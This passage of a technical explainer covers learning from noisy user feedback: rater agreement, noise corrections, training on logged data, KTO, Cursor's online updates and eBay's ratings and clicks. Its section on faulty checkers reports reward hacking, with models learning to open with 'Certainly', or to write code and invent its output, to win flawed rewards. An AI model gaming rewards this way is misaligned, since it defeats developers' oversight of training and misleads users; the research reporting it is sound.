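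Inconsistency did the most damage at realistic levels. Harshness mattered only in the extreme case, where a score of 0.3 becomes 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, and almost everything looks equally bad. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to human-like ratings, but none of these distortions makes a worse translation score higher on average than a better one. Rounding can produce ties but no reversals, the noise averages to zero, and raising scores to a positive power preserves their order. The experiment therefore tests only errors that slow learning, not errors that change which output scores highest on average.

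A distortion that preserves the order of individual outputs can still affect what a model learns, because each of the model's behaviours affects many sentences. Suppose one behaviour always produces translations worth 0.5, while another produces translations worth 0.9 half the time and 0.2 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.55, but a lenient rater with ρ = 0.5 would give the first an average score of 0.71 and the second 0.70, so training would favour the first.

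### How well real raters agree

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same output agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure. If raters all prefer fluent but incorrect answers, their ratings are reliable but not a valid measure of accuracy.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured the reliability of human feedback after star ratings from eBay users had failed to improve a translation system. Sixteen raters scored 800 German-to-English translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared them in 400 pairs. All were university students fluent in both languages, and none saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items appeared twice, which showed how consistent each rater was.

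The study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point scores | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| After keeping only the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16) | 0.39 (5 of 14) |
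| After dropping the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Standardising means subtracting a rater's average score from each of their scores and dividing the result by the standard deviation of their scores. It works like a separate baseline for each rater, so it removes consistent harshness or leniency. The two filtered figures for scores also include this step. Pairwise choices cannot be standardised this way because they have no scale. The raters were somewhat more consistent with themselves when making pairwise choices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

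*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* reports an advantage of scores over choices, but this advantage appears only after discarding at least half of the raters, which would be hard to do with users.

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the ratings to adapt a general translation system to TED talks. They trained it either directly on the rated translations or on new translations scored by a reward model. For comparison, they repeated both methods with scores computed automatically from reference translations.

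| Source of the reward | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| Human scores, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on human choices | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on human scores | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Unlimited automatic scores | 32.5 |

Human scores produced a gain of 1.1 points through the reward model, only 0.1 less than automatic scores of the same translations. The small number of translations evidently limited the gain more than the raters' disagreements did. Using only data from the eight most consistent raters also left the result at 28.1.

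However, besides the human scores, the reward model also learned from 90,000 translations of other material with automatic scores based on references, so part of the gain may come from those. Even with this extra data, its predictions had a correlation of only −0.22 with an automatic measure of translation errors, where −1 would be perfect. A weak reward model can still help if its errors don't consistently favour bad translations.

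### When pooling judgements helps

The study could tolerate low agreement partly because it averaged the scores of several raters. If three people independently judge whether a translation is acceptable, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five people the figure is 83.7%, and with enough people it approaches 100%. Averaging scores improves reliability in a similar way. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of an average, gives a joint reliability of about 0.86 for sixteen raters whose individual agreement is 0.28.

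These calculations assume independent errors. Suppose instead that one translation in five contains a mistake that fools everybody, and that errors on the rest are independent. If each person is still right 70% of the time overall, a majority of three is right only 76.6% of the time, and no number of people can raise this above 80%. Pooling votes can also increase a wrong translation's lead over a correct one. If three users vote on each of the two translations from earlier, approval of the fluent wrong one rises from 70% to 78.4% and approval of the clumsy correct one rises from 60% to 64.8%, so the wrong one's lead grows from 10 points to almost 14.

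Language models used as judges make many of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together give only about as much information as two independent votes. Users of one product may be more varied than these models, but they see the same fluent text and often lack the same knowledge.

When raters' errors are independent, three ratings of three different outputs reduce the noise in the update at least as much as three ratings of one output, because training already averages over outputs. Collecting several ratings of the same output is most useful when outputs are scarce, or when a developer wants to find out which raters to trust.

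### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A developer may have several weak signals about the same answer, such as a thumbs-up, copied text and the user not repeating the question. More accurate signals should carry more weight. Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates each signal's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between signals, without any ground-truth labels.

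The simplest version needs three sources with independent errors, each equally accurate on good and bad answers. Let c be twice a source's accuracy minus one, so that a source that is right 80% of the time has c = 0.6 and one that guesses has c = 0. For any two sources, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their c values. Three sources form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for the three accuracies.

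Suppose the thumbs-up agrees with copying 62% of the time and with the absence of a repeated question 56% of the time, while those two agree with each other 54% of the time. The three products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. For the thumbs-up,

c = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6

so it is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for copying and 60% for the absence of a repeated question. In the best weighted vote, the thumbs-up outweighs the other two combined. The result is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a simple majority.

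Shared errors make this method's estimates badly wrong. Suppose copying and the absence of a repeated question always occur together, and each is right only 60% of the time. Because they always agree, the formula rates both as 100% accurate and lowers the estimated accuracy of the thumbs-up from 80% to 56%. Developers can build known dependencies into the model, but this doesn't help if every source has the same fault. If users give a convincing wrong answer a thumbs-up, copy it and don't ask again, comparing the sources can't reveal the error.

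### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often users approve bad outputs and reject good ones, a simple formula can undo the average effect:

corrected reward = (observed reward − share of bad outputs approved) / J

If ratings flip at random 30% of the time, the correction counts a thumbs-up as 1.75 and a thumbs-down as −0.75. A good output then earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. Researchers first used this correction for classifiers with noisy training labels, and Wang, Liu and Li extended it in 2020 to reinforcement learning with what they called perturbed rewards.

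The correction gives the right average but adds no information, so the developer still needs about six times as many ratings. The correction subtracts one constant, as a baseline does, and divides by another, which has the same effect as taking larger training steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about one recent version.

Correction is more useful when error rates differ between groups. If German speakers flip 10% of their judgements and French speakers flip 40%, the measured difference between good and bad outputs shrinks to 0.8 of its true size in German and 0.2 in French. Without correction, German feedback would have four times as much influence on training. Dividing each group's feedback by its J (0.8 or 0.2) restores the balance, although the French signal remains much noisier.

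The developer first has to estimate the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this for a program that checks answers to mathematics problems and often rejects correct ones. A small language model rechecks rejected answers to estimate how often the program wrongly rejects an answer, and the correction uses that estimate. Careful annotators could recheck a sample of user ratings in the same way.

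Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such a correction and four other modified training methods on a set of mathematics problems in which half of the answer keys were wrong. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and all finished more than 3% below training on clean data. The correction assumes that errors occur at random, but these wrong answers depended on the question, and a developer can't tell from the average error rate which judgements are wrong.

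### Experiments with faulty checkers

Most recent experiments on noisy rewards use automatic checkers in place of users. A program compares a mathematical answer with a key or runs tests on generated code. Researchers can then add errors of a known kind and measure performance with the original checker. These experiments test how each kind of error affects a language model, but they don't measure how often users make it.

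Experiments with random flips mostly agree with the formulas. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs, its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. But slower learning still matters when training stops after a fixed time. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful approvals, compared with 20.8 without noise. The two noisy scores should have been closer if J alone determined the score.

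Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the pattern of random flips matters too. They trained a model on short Python problems with groups of eight answers, reversing either the scores of all eight answers together or each answer's score independently. Reversing 10% of groups left the best validation score at 0.891, close to the 0.900 without noise, while reversing 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864. Flipping a whole group reverses the order of its answers but keeps it consistent, whereas independent flips scramble the comparisons within the group. Feedback from separate users resembles the independent flips. The evidence is thin because the independent condition had only two training runs and there were only 90 validation problems.

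Some models also tolerate noise much better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A different model collapsed at 30% noise, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level. Training can fail even when the expected update points the right way, because a real run takes finite, noisy steps.

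Egashira and colleagues ran the clearest test of errors that depend on the output. They trained models on sums with decimals and altered the checker in several ways. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common equation format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. These rejections only delayed learning because a correct answer in another format could still earn the reward.

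Approving wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the models learned to get close. After about 50 steps almost every answer earned the reward, and training stalled because exact answers earned no more than approximate ones. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and soon stopped improving. When it was "python", they wrote code, invented its output and got almost every problem wrong. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

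The damage also depends on whether the model encounters the error during training and is rewarded for exploiting it. Egashira and colleagues observed complete collapse even when the checker initially approved very few wrong answers, because training made those answers more common. But when a trigger word earned approval only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Users who occasionally reward a confident tone may therefore do little harm, but those who do so reliably could change what the model learns.

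Zhu and Kang show how easily researchers can mistake one kind of error for another. Earlier studies had reported that models learn well even from wholly incorrect answer keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such set and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the trained model scored 8% to 10% lower on mathematics tests than one trained on clean data. The wrong answers came from the model they then trained, so it already tended to produce the answers that earned false rewards. In a separate test on database queries, correcting human annotators' mistakes raised accuracy by 5% to 12%.

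Some repeated errors don't affect performance on other tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines tests that accept the same wrong programs every time, so the errors persist on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that such tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. A loophole in one task may not help in another, unlike a word or tone that wins approval everywhere.

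Error rates measured before training can be a poor guide to error rates later. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Users could also miss more of a model's mistakes as those mistakes become more fluent, so a developer would need to recheck a sample of user ratings after each round of training.

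## Learning from old logs and from live users

The updates described so far assume that the model in training has just produced the outputs that users judged. Researchers call these outputs and their feedback on-policy data. Most products instead store each request, the output and the user's reaction, and developers train on these logged data weeks or months later, often after they have changed the model. They then have to use reactions to one model's outputs to work out how another model should behave.

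Developers have good reasons to wait before updating a system on user feedback. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* calls immediate updates too risky, because users may be malicious or unrepresentative, and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, add that companies want to test a new system before they release it, and that updating during use slows the service down.

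### Feedback on an earlier model

In the earlier example, the model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B is good and earns a reward of 1. Suppose the model has since improved, and the probabilities are now 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward in the old log is still 0.2, although the new model would average 0.6.

Training on the old log can even undo the improvement. Suppose users give bad outputs one star and good ones two. Averaged over fresh outputs from the new model, the score-function update to the three logits is (−0.18, 0.24, −0.06), which favours B. Averaged over the old log, it is (0.34, −0.32, −0.02), which favours A, because the old model produced A so often that A's one-star ratings add up to more than B's few two-star ratings. Subtracting a baseline of 1.2 stars from each rating would make the update from the old log favour B. A baseline never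 changes the average update with on-policy data, but it does here, so the developer can no longer choose one merely to reduce noise.

The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each logged reward by the new model's probability for that output and divides it by the old model's:

estimated reward = (1/n) × Σ R(yᵢ) × P_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P_old(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over the n entries in the log. In the example, each logged A counts 0.43 times, each B three times and each C once. B makes up a fifth of the log, so the estimate is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is correct. The method works because outputs enter the log in proportion to P_old, and dividing by P_old cancels this.

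The correction makes the estimate noisier. A weighted reward in the example is usually 0 and occasionally 3, so its variance is 1.44, compared with 0.24 for rewards from the new model itself. The developer therefore needs six times as many ratings for the same accuracy. The noise is worse for whole sentences, because the ratio for a sentence is the product of the ratios for its words. If the new model makes each of twenty words 1.2 times as likely as the old model did, the rating for that sentence counts 38 times.

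### When the old system always showed its top output

Importance weighting also requires the old system to have had some chance of producing every output that the new one might produce. Many products break this condition on purpose. A translation service, for example, shows only its most likely translation, because a less likely one shown to test users' reactions would usually be worse. Researchers call this deterministic logging. Under the old system, every logged output then has probability 1 and every other output has probability 0.

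If the old system in the example always showed A, the log would contain no information about B, however many users had reacted. Dividing by 1 also corrects nothing, so the importance-weighted estimate shrinks to

plain objective = (1/n) × Σ R(yᵢ) × P_new(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Maximising the plain objective can reinforce bad outputs along with good ones. Suppose a log contains two outputs, given in reply to two different requests. One earned a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the new model gives each a probability of 0.5. The plain objective is (0.45 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.25, and it rises to 0.5 if the model becomes certain to repeat both. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved that, in general, the plain objective is highest when every logged output with a reward above zero has a probability of 1. Importance weighting with random logging has the same flaw.

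On-policy training avoids this. A reward of 0.1 still raises a bad output's probability, but the model also samples better answers to the same request, and their larger rewards push that probability back down. A log with one output per request has no other answers to provide this correction.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested two remedies on translation. The simpler one divides by the total probability of the logged outputs:

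self-normalised objective = Σ R(yᵢ) × P_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σ P_new(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the average reward in the log, weighted by how likely the new model is to repeat each output. Raising both probabilities together no longer helps, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally:

| Probability of the good and bad output | Plain objective | Self-normalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
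| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0.005 | 0.90 |

The third row shows the main benefit. Making the bad output less likely lowers the plain objective and raises the self-normalised one.

The last row shows a new fault. The self-normalised objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 even when the model almost never produces either logged output, as long as it never produces the bad one. Lawrence and colleagues also proved that the objective is highest when at least one output with the top reward keeps some probability and every output with a lower reward has none, even one that scored only slightly less. The objective doesn't control where the freed probability goes, so the new model may prefer outputs worse than those in the log. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training as soon as results on separate test material start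 to fall.

Subtracting the average reward is another partial remedy. In the example, the two rewards become 0.4 and −0.4, so the plain objective also rises when the bad output becomes less likely. But this too does not specify what the model should produce instead.

### Predicting rewards for outputs that no user saw

The second remedy that Lawrence and colleagues tested uses a reward model to fill in the missing information. They call it doubly controlled because it combines self-normalisation with a predicted reward, R̂:

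(1/n) × Σ [ (R(yᵢ) − R̂(yᵢ)) × wᵢ + Σ R̂(y) × P_new(y | xᵢ) ]

The weight wᵢ is the new model's probability for the logged output, divided by the average of these probabilities over the log. The inner sum covers all possible outputs for a request, or in practice a sample of them. It gives the reward the new model would receive if the predictions were right. The first term adjusts this estimate wherever a user's rating differed from the prediction.

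Suppose a user gave the translation "Heavy thunderstorm about the capital" two stars. Self-normalised training would make that translation less likely, but the probability could shift to "under the capital" as easily as to "over the capital". A reward model that scores "over" at 0.9 and "under" at 0.2 would shift it towards "over", the correct translation. But if the reward model is wrong about outputs that no user rated, the log can't be used to correct it.

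Lawrence and colleagues adapted one translation system to TED talks using 122,000 logged translations, and another to news using 30,000. A program with hidden reference translations again simulated the users.

| Training | BLEU on TED talks | BLEU on news |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Self-normalised | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Doubly controlled | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Doubly controlled, with a fitted multiplier | +2.0 | +1.1 |
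| Tuned on references | +2.8 | +2.8 |

The fitted multiplier scales the predictions according to how closely they track the real rewards. With it, training on the log alone closed 72% of the gap on TED talks and 40% on news. The reward model predicted the scores of single translations poorly, with an average error of 15 BLEU points on TED sentences. But the errors mostly cancelled out, so its average prediction over all sentences was off by only 0.7 points.

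Surprisingly, deterministic logging did hardly any harm. When Lawrence and colleagues repeated the experiment with a log of randomly sampled translations, the best gain on TED talks was 2.1 points, almost the same as before. According to earlier theory, learning from a log is impossible unless the old system explored. They suggest that the variety of requests makes up for the lack of exploration. A system that always shows its top translation may still render "über" as "over" in one sentence and "about" in another, depending on the words around it, and users' reactions across many sentences then show which translation works in which context. This can't help with a word that the old system never used. The experiment was also an easy case, because the simulated ratings were accurate and the linear models only reordered lists of up to 1,000 candidates.

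Self-normalisation is difficult in practice with neural models because it needs the current model's probability for every output in the log, and these probabilities change with every training step. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, normalise over one small batch at a time. They also replace each output's probability with the geometric mean of its word probabilities, since otherwise long outputs would hardly count. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, keep the whole log in the denominator but recalculate the denominator only four times per pass through the data. In their tests, this worked better than calculating it once at the start, which gave no benefit.

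### Training only on well-rated outputs

A developer can avoid all these objectives by keeping the outputs that users rated highly and training on them as references. This is ordinary supervised training, which is stable and familiar and doesn't need the old model's probabilities. In effect, it gives every kept output a reward of one and every other output a reward of zero.

Lawrence and Riezler compared this filtering with the objectives above, using feedback from people. Their system turned questions about maps, such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?", into database queries. Few users can read such queries, so a program translated each one into short statements about details such as the town and the kind of place, and nine recruited users marked the statements right or wrong. They judged 995 queries once each, taking 16 seconds per query on average, and marked 531 as entirely correct.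 Lawrence and Riezler then repeated the experiment with simulated feedback on 22,765 queries. The starting system scored 57.5% on F1, which combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of answers that are correct.

| Training | Gain from 995 human judgements | Gain from 22,765 simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering for fully correct queries | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Plain objective | 0.6 | 4.4 |
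| Self-normalised | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Rewards for each part of a query | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Rewards for each part, self-normalised | 1.0 | 7.0 |

With the small human log, the plain objective improved significantly on the starting system, but filtering did not. With the large log, filtering did better than both the plain and the self-normalised objectives. This may be because the plain objective scales each update by the model's current probability for the output, so the model learns least from correct queries to which it assigns low probability. Filtering gives all correct queries the same weight.

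The best method on both logs used users' judgements of individual statements. It could learn from the correct parts of the 464 queries that filtering threw away. About 90% of the mistakes it fixed after training on human feedback were wrong map labels. For example, the old system had looked for a florist under the general label for retail land. The form of the feedback therefore mattered more here than the choice of objective. However, few products can break their outputs into statements that a user can check in seconds.

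Training on any outputs that suit the task can improve a model, whether or not users liked them. In the eBay study, five-star translations were no more useful for training than a random selection of the same size. A developer who filters by rating should therefore run the same training on a random subset to check whether any gain comes from the ratings or from the text alone.

Filtering also ignores what users disliked. Lawrence and Riezler describe a 2017 system that sent rejected queries to experts and trained on both their corrections and the approved queries. This recovers the lost information, but the developer has to pay for references again, though only where the system failed.

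### Learning from unpaired thumbs

Many products record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for individual answers. The most common methods for training on preferences can't use these ratings directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, needs a better and a worse answer to the same request. It trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

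Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a yes or no for each answer. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model it started from:

r = log [ P(y | x) / P_start(y | x) ]

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The losses, which training tries to reduce, are

liked answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (r − z)))

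disliked answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β × (z − r)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, normally about 0.1, sets how quickly the function levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much liked and disliked answers count. The reference point z is an estimate of the average r over the model's own answers. It works somewhat like a baseline, since a liked answer has to gain more than the average answer does. To save time, Ethayarajh and colleagues compute this estimate by pairing each request with the answer to a different request in the same batch.

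The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends, so examples far from the middle have little effect on the model. Suppose a user gave a thumbs-up to a bad answer of 100 words, and training on the rest of the data has since made each of its words about a third less likely. Then r is about −40, and with z at zero the answer's effect on the model is only 7% of what it was at the start. KTO therefore largely ignores labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Many of these labels are mistakes, but others are correct and hard to learn, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the method may neglect those too. KTO doesn't protect against errors that users make consistently, because those labels agree with one another.

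The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The method's default weights for liked and disliked answers are equal, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), following this theory, says that a thumbs-down should move the model more than a thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones. If a log has ten thumbs-down for each thumbs-up, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down. They suggest the opposite balance for tasks such as preventing toxic replies, where avoiding bad outputs matters most.

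KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues made its training data by splitting DPO's pairs and discarding the pairings. On one set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with DPO scored 40.0% and one trained with KTO scored 53.5%. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. In another test, it outperformed DPO with 90% of the preferred answers removed from its training data. A cruder method that gave preferred answers +1 and the others −1 also matched DPO on all but the largest model, which suggests that separate labels for two answers keep much of the useful information in a comparison between them.

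Most of these labels, though, came from comparisons by annotators or a language model, and none came from people using a product. Someone comparing two answers can see faults that a user with only one answer may miss. Ethayarajh and colleagues left tests in deployed systems to later work.

Later methods keep the unpaired labels and change the loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, published in 2025, which trains the model as a classifier that uses a score based on r to separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down answers. Reducing this loss also reduces an upper limit on DPO's loss. Unlike KTO's loss, the classifier's loss still produces large updates for answers that the model gets badly wrong, so the model should learn more from difficult correct labels but also more from mistaken ones. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a similar loss,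 its mathematics score fell from 53.5% to 42.5% in a test of one model on one dataset. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO's approach to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word.

### Cursor's two-hour cycle

Cursor avoids the problem of old logs by collecting new feedback after every update to Tab, its edit-suggestion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains Tab with the score-function gradient, which is correct only for outputs from the current model. Cursor therefore releases each version, gathers users' reactions to it, and makes one update before releasing the next. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

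The reward has to teach the model both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing, because a stream of bad suggestions distracts people. In the company's simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show only suggestions above that level. The same algebra works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether the model could then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

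A more common design adds a filter without changing the model. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, which found that a small separate model scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Such a filter can only block bad suggestions, whereas Cursor's training can also change what the model suggests. But a model gets no feedback when it shows nothing, so if it wrongly learns to stay silent in some situation, it may not unlearn this.

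Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions has barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose programmers accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model. They would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

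Greater selectivity could account for almost all of this. If the old model had withheld 210 suggestions that nobody wanted, programmers would have accepted 300 of the remaining 790, and the accept rate would have risen by 27%. But no filter is that accurate. If programmers would have accepted a tenth of the withheld suggestions, selectivity alone would have raised the rate by 18%, and the rest would have to come from better suggestions. The two published figures aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed. Cursor could measure this by having the old model withhold the same share of its suggestions and comparing its accept rate with the new model's.

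Interrupting programmers less often for the same amount of accepted code is still an improvement, and it was the company's goal. It is weaker evidence that the model has become better at writing code. The accept rate also doesn't measure what happens afterwards, such as whether the programmer soon deletes the accepted edit.

### Risk, delay and control

Live training suits Cursor's product unusually well. Programmers can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, their reactions come within seconds, and even a 1.5-hour round covers about 25 million requests. Users who accept bad code have to deal with it, so few have a reason to mislead the system. A medical translation service has none of these advantages. Its errors could hurt patients before anyone noticed them, and its users may learn only weeks later, if ever, that a translation was wrong. Any small product would also struggle to collect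 enough reactions between updates. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, where tasks are longer and mistakes can do more damage.

In live training, users soon see a model's new mistakes, and their reactions can help correct those mistakes in the next round. A model trained on a log may develop mistakes that the old system never made, and the log contains no reactions to them. But a flaw in the reward also takes effect faster in live training. A developer with a log can inspect the data, remove abusive ratings, train several versions and discard any that look wrong, whereas a two-hour cycle of live training leaves time only for automatic checks.

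Even so, a log gives the developer less control than it seems to, because it predicts a new model's performance poorly. Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 randomly logged translations to estimate the BLEU score of the system tuned on references, which they could also measure directly. They tried three estimators on two tasks. In five of the six cases the average error was between 4 and 8 points, although the two systems differed by less than 3. An estimate that inaccurate can't show whether the new system is better than the old one. A developer who trains on a log still needs another test before release, such as references, paid judges or a trial with a few users.

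A service can also combine the two approaches. Lawrence and colleagues assume a service that shows most users its top translation and a small share a randomly sampled one. The sampled translations have known probabilities, so importance weighting is valid for them, and keeping the share small limits how many people see experimental outputs. As the model changes, the weights on older log entries become more uneven, so the service has to keep collecting new entries.

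## Do ratings and clicks measure quality?

Users' ratings can be reliable, meaning that they agree with one another, without being a valid measure of quality. For example, if a shopping site asks people to rate the translation of a product's name and they all rate the product instead, their ratings may agree closely but contain no information about the translation.

A developer can estimate reliability from repeated ratings alone, but testing validity requires outside evidence, such as an expert's opinion or an improvement in a system trained on the ratings. In their eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues applied both tests to feedback from real users of a translation system.

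### Star ratings on eBay

eBay translated English product titles into Spanish by machine. Visitors who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and five stars with an invitation to rate the translation, but no explanation of what each number meant. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Over half of the titles had the full five stars.

Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the titles. The correlation between their average ratings and the users' was −0.05, effectively zero. But the experts hardly agreed with one another either, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

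Such low agreement makes the experts a poor standard, because two noisy measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Their expected correlation is then the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With kappa as a rough measure of reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three experts a reliability of about 0.29. If the users' averages had a reliability of only 0.2, the correlation should still have been about 0.24, and with 1,000 titles chance would rarely shift it by more than 0.06. Disagreement among the experts therefore can't explain the result by itself, and the users' ratings must have been either almost pure noise or mostly about something other than what the experts rated.

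Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that users' ratings might reflect things other than quality, including the product, its picture, the user's satisfaction with the purchase, and malice. They also asked three more annotators whether they agreed with 2,000 of the ratings. A majority of the three agreed with 42.3% of them, mostly the high ones.

Some of the low user ratings may have been deserved. One translated title for bean seeds averaged one star from users and 4.66 from experts. The English title listed the varieties "Purple King" and "Green Top Crop". The Spanish version left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the end, which turned the two varieties into purple and "green Top Crop King".

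### Training on the stars

The second test was whether the star ratings could improve a translation system. Before the test, the system had trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles.

| Training | BLEU on product titles |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| Shuffled stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |
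| Imitating only five-star translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Using the stars as rewards, with the methods for old logs described earlier, did not help. Reassigning the stars to translations at random gave the same score, so the system had learned nothing from how individual translations were rated. The same method could learn from accurate simulated scores for similar titles, reaching 30.19. Shuffling those scores brought it back down to 28.20.

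A reward model did no better, as its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with users' ratings, compared with 0.88 for simulated scores. Training against it raised the predicted rating from 53.93 to 55.42 but left BLEU almost unchanged at 28.41, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

The last three rows of the table show much larger gains, but the star ratings contributed little to them. Here the system used logged translations as references and was also rewarded for producing similar ones. The logged translations came from eBay's production system, which could already translate product titles, so the new system learned the vocabulary and style by copying its output. Even supervised training on the log without the rewards reached 31.98, slightly above the 31.7 from the same training on reference translations of product titles.

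The differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant, but this was a weak test of star ratings because high ratings were so common that 55% of the random selection also had five stars. Training on only the worst-rated titles would have been a stronger test.

### Searches that ended in a click

eBay also had a record of what people did. When a shopper searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked a title, eBay stored it along with the original query. Kreutzer and colleagues removed searches whose query was the same in both languages, and those where over 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 examples, or 15% of the collection.

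A click alone is weak evidence of a translation's quality, because the shopper may have liked the photograph or the price. The study therefore used clicks only to find titles that probably matched what the shopper wanted, then rewarded translations for containing words from the shopper's query.

In one example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked a title in which the system had translated "lock" as "cerradura", a word more often used for the lock on a door. The title contained one of the two query words, so its query recall was 50%. With "candado", it would have been 100%.

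The query is more like part of a reference translation than like a star rating, because it contains words that the translation should probably use. A program can check any translation against the query, including translations no shopper has seen. The developers could therefore score several translations of each title and reward individual words, which a single star rating per title doesn't allow.

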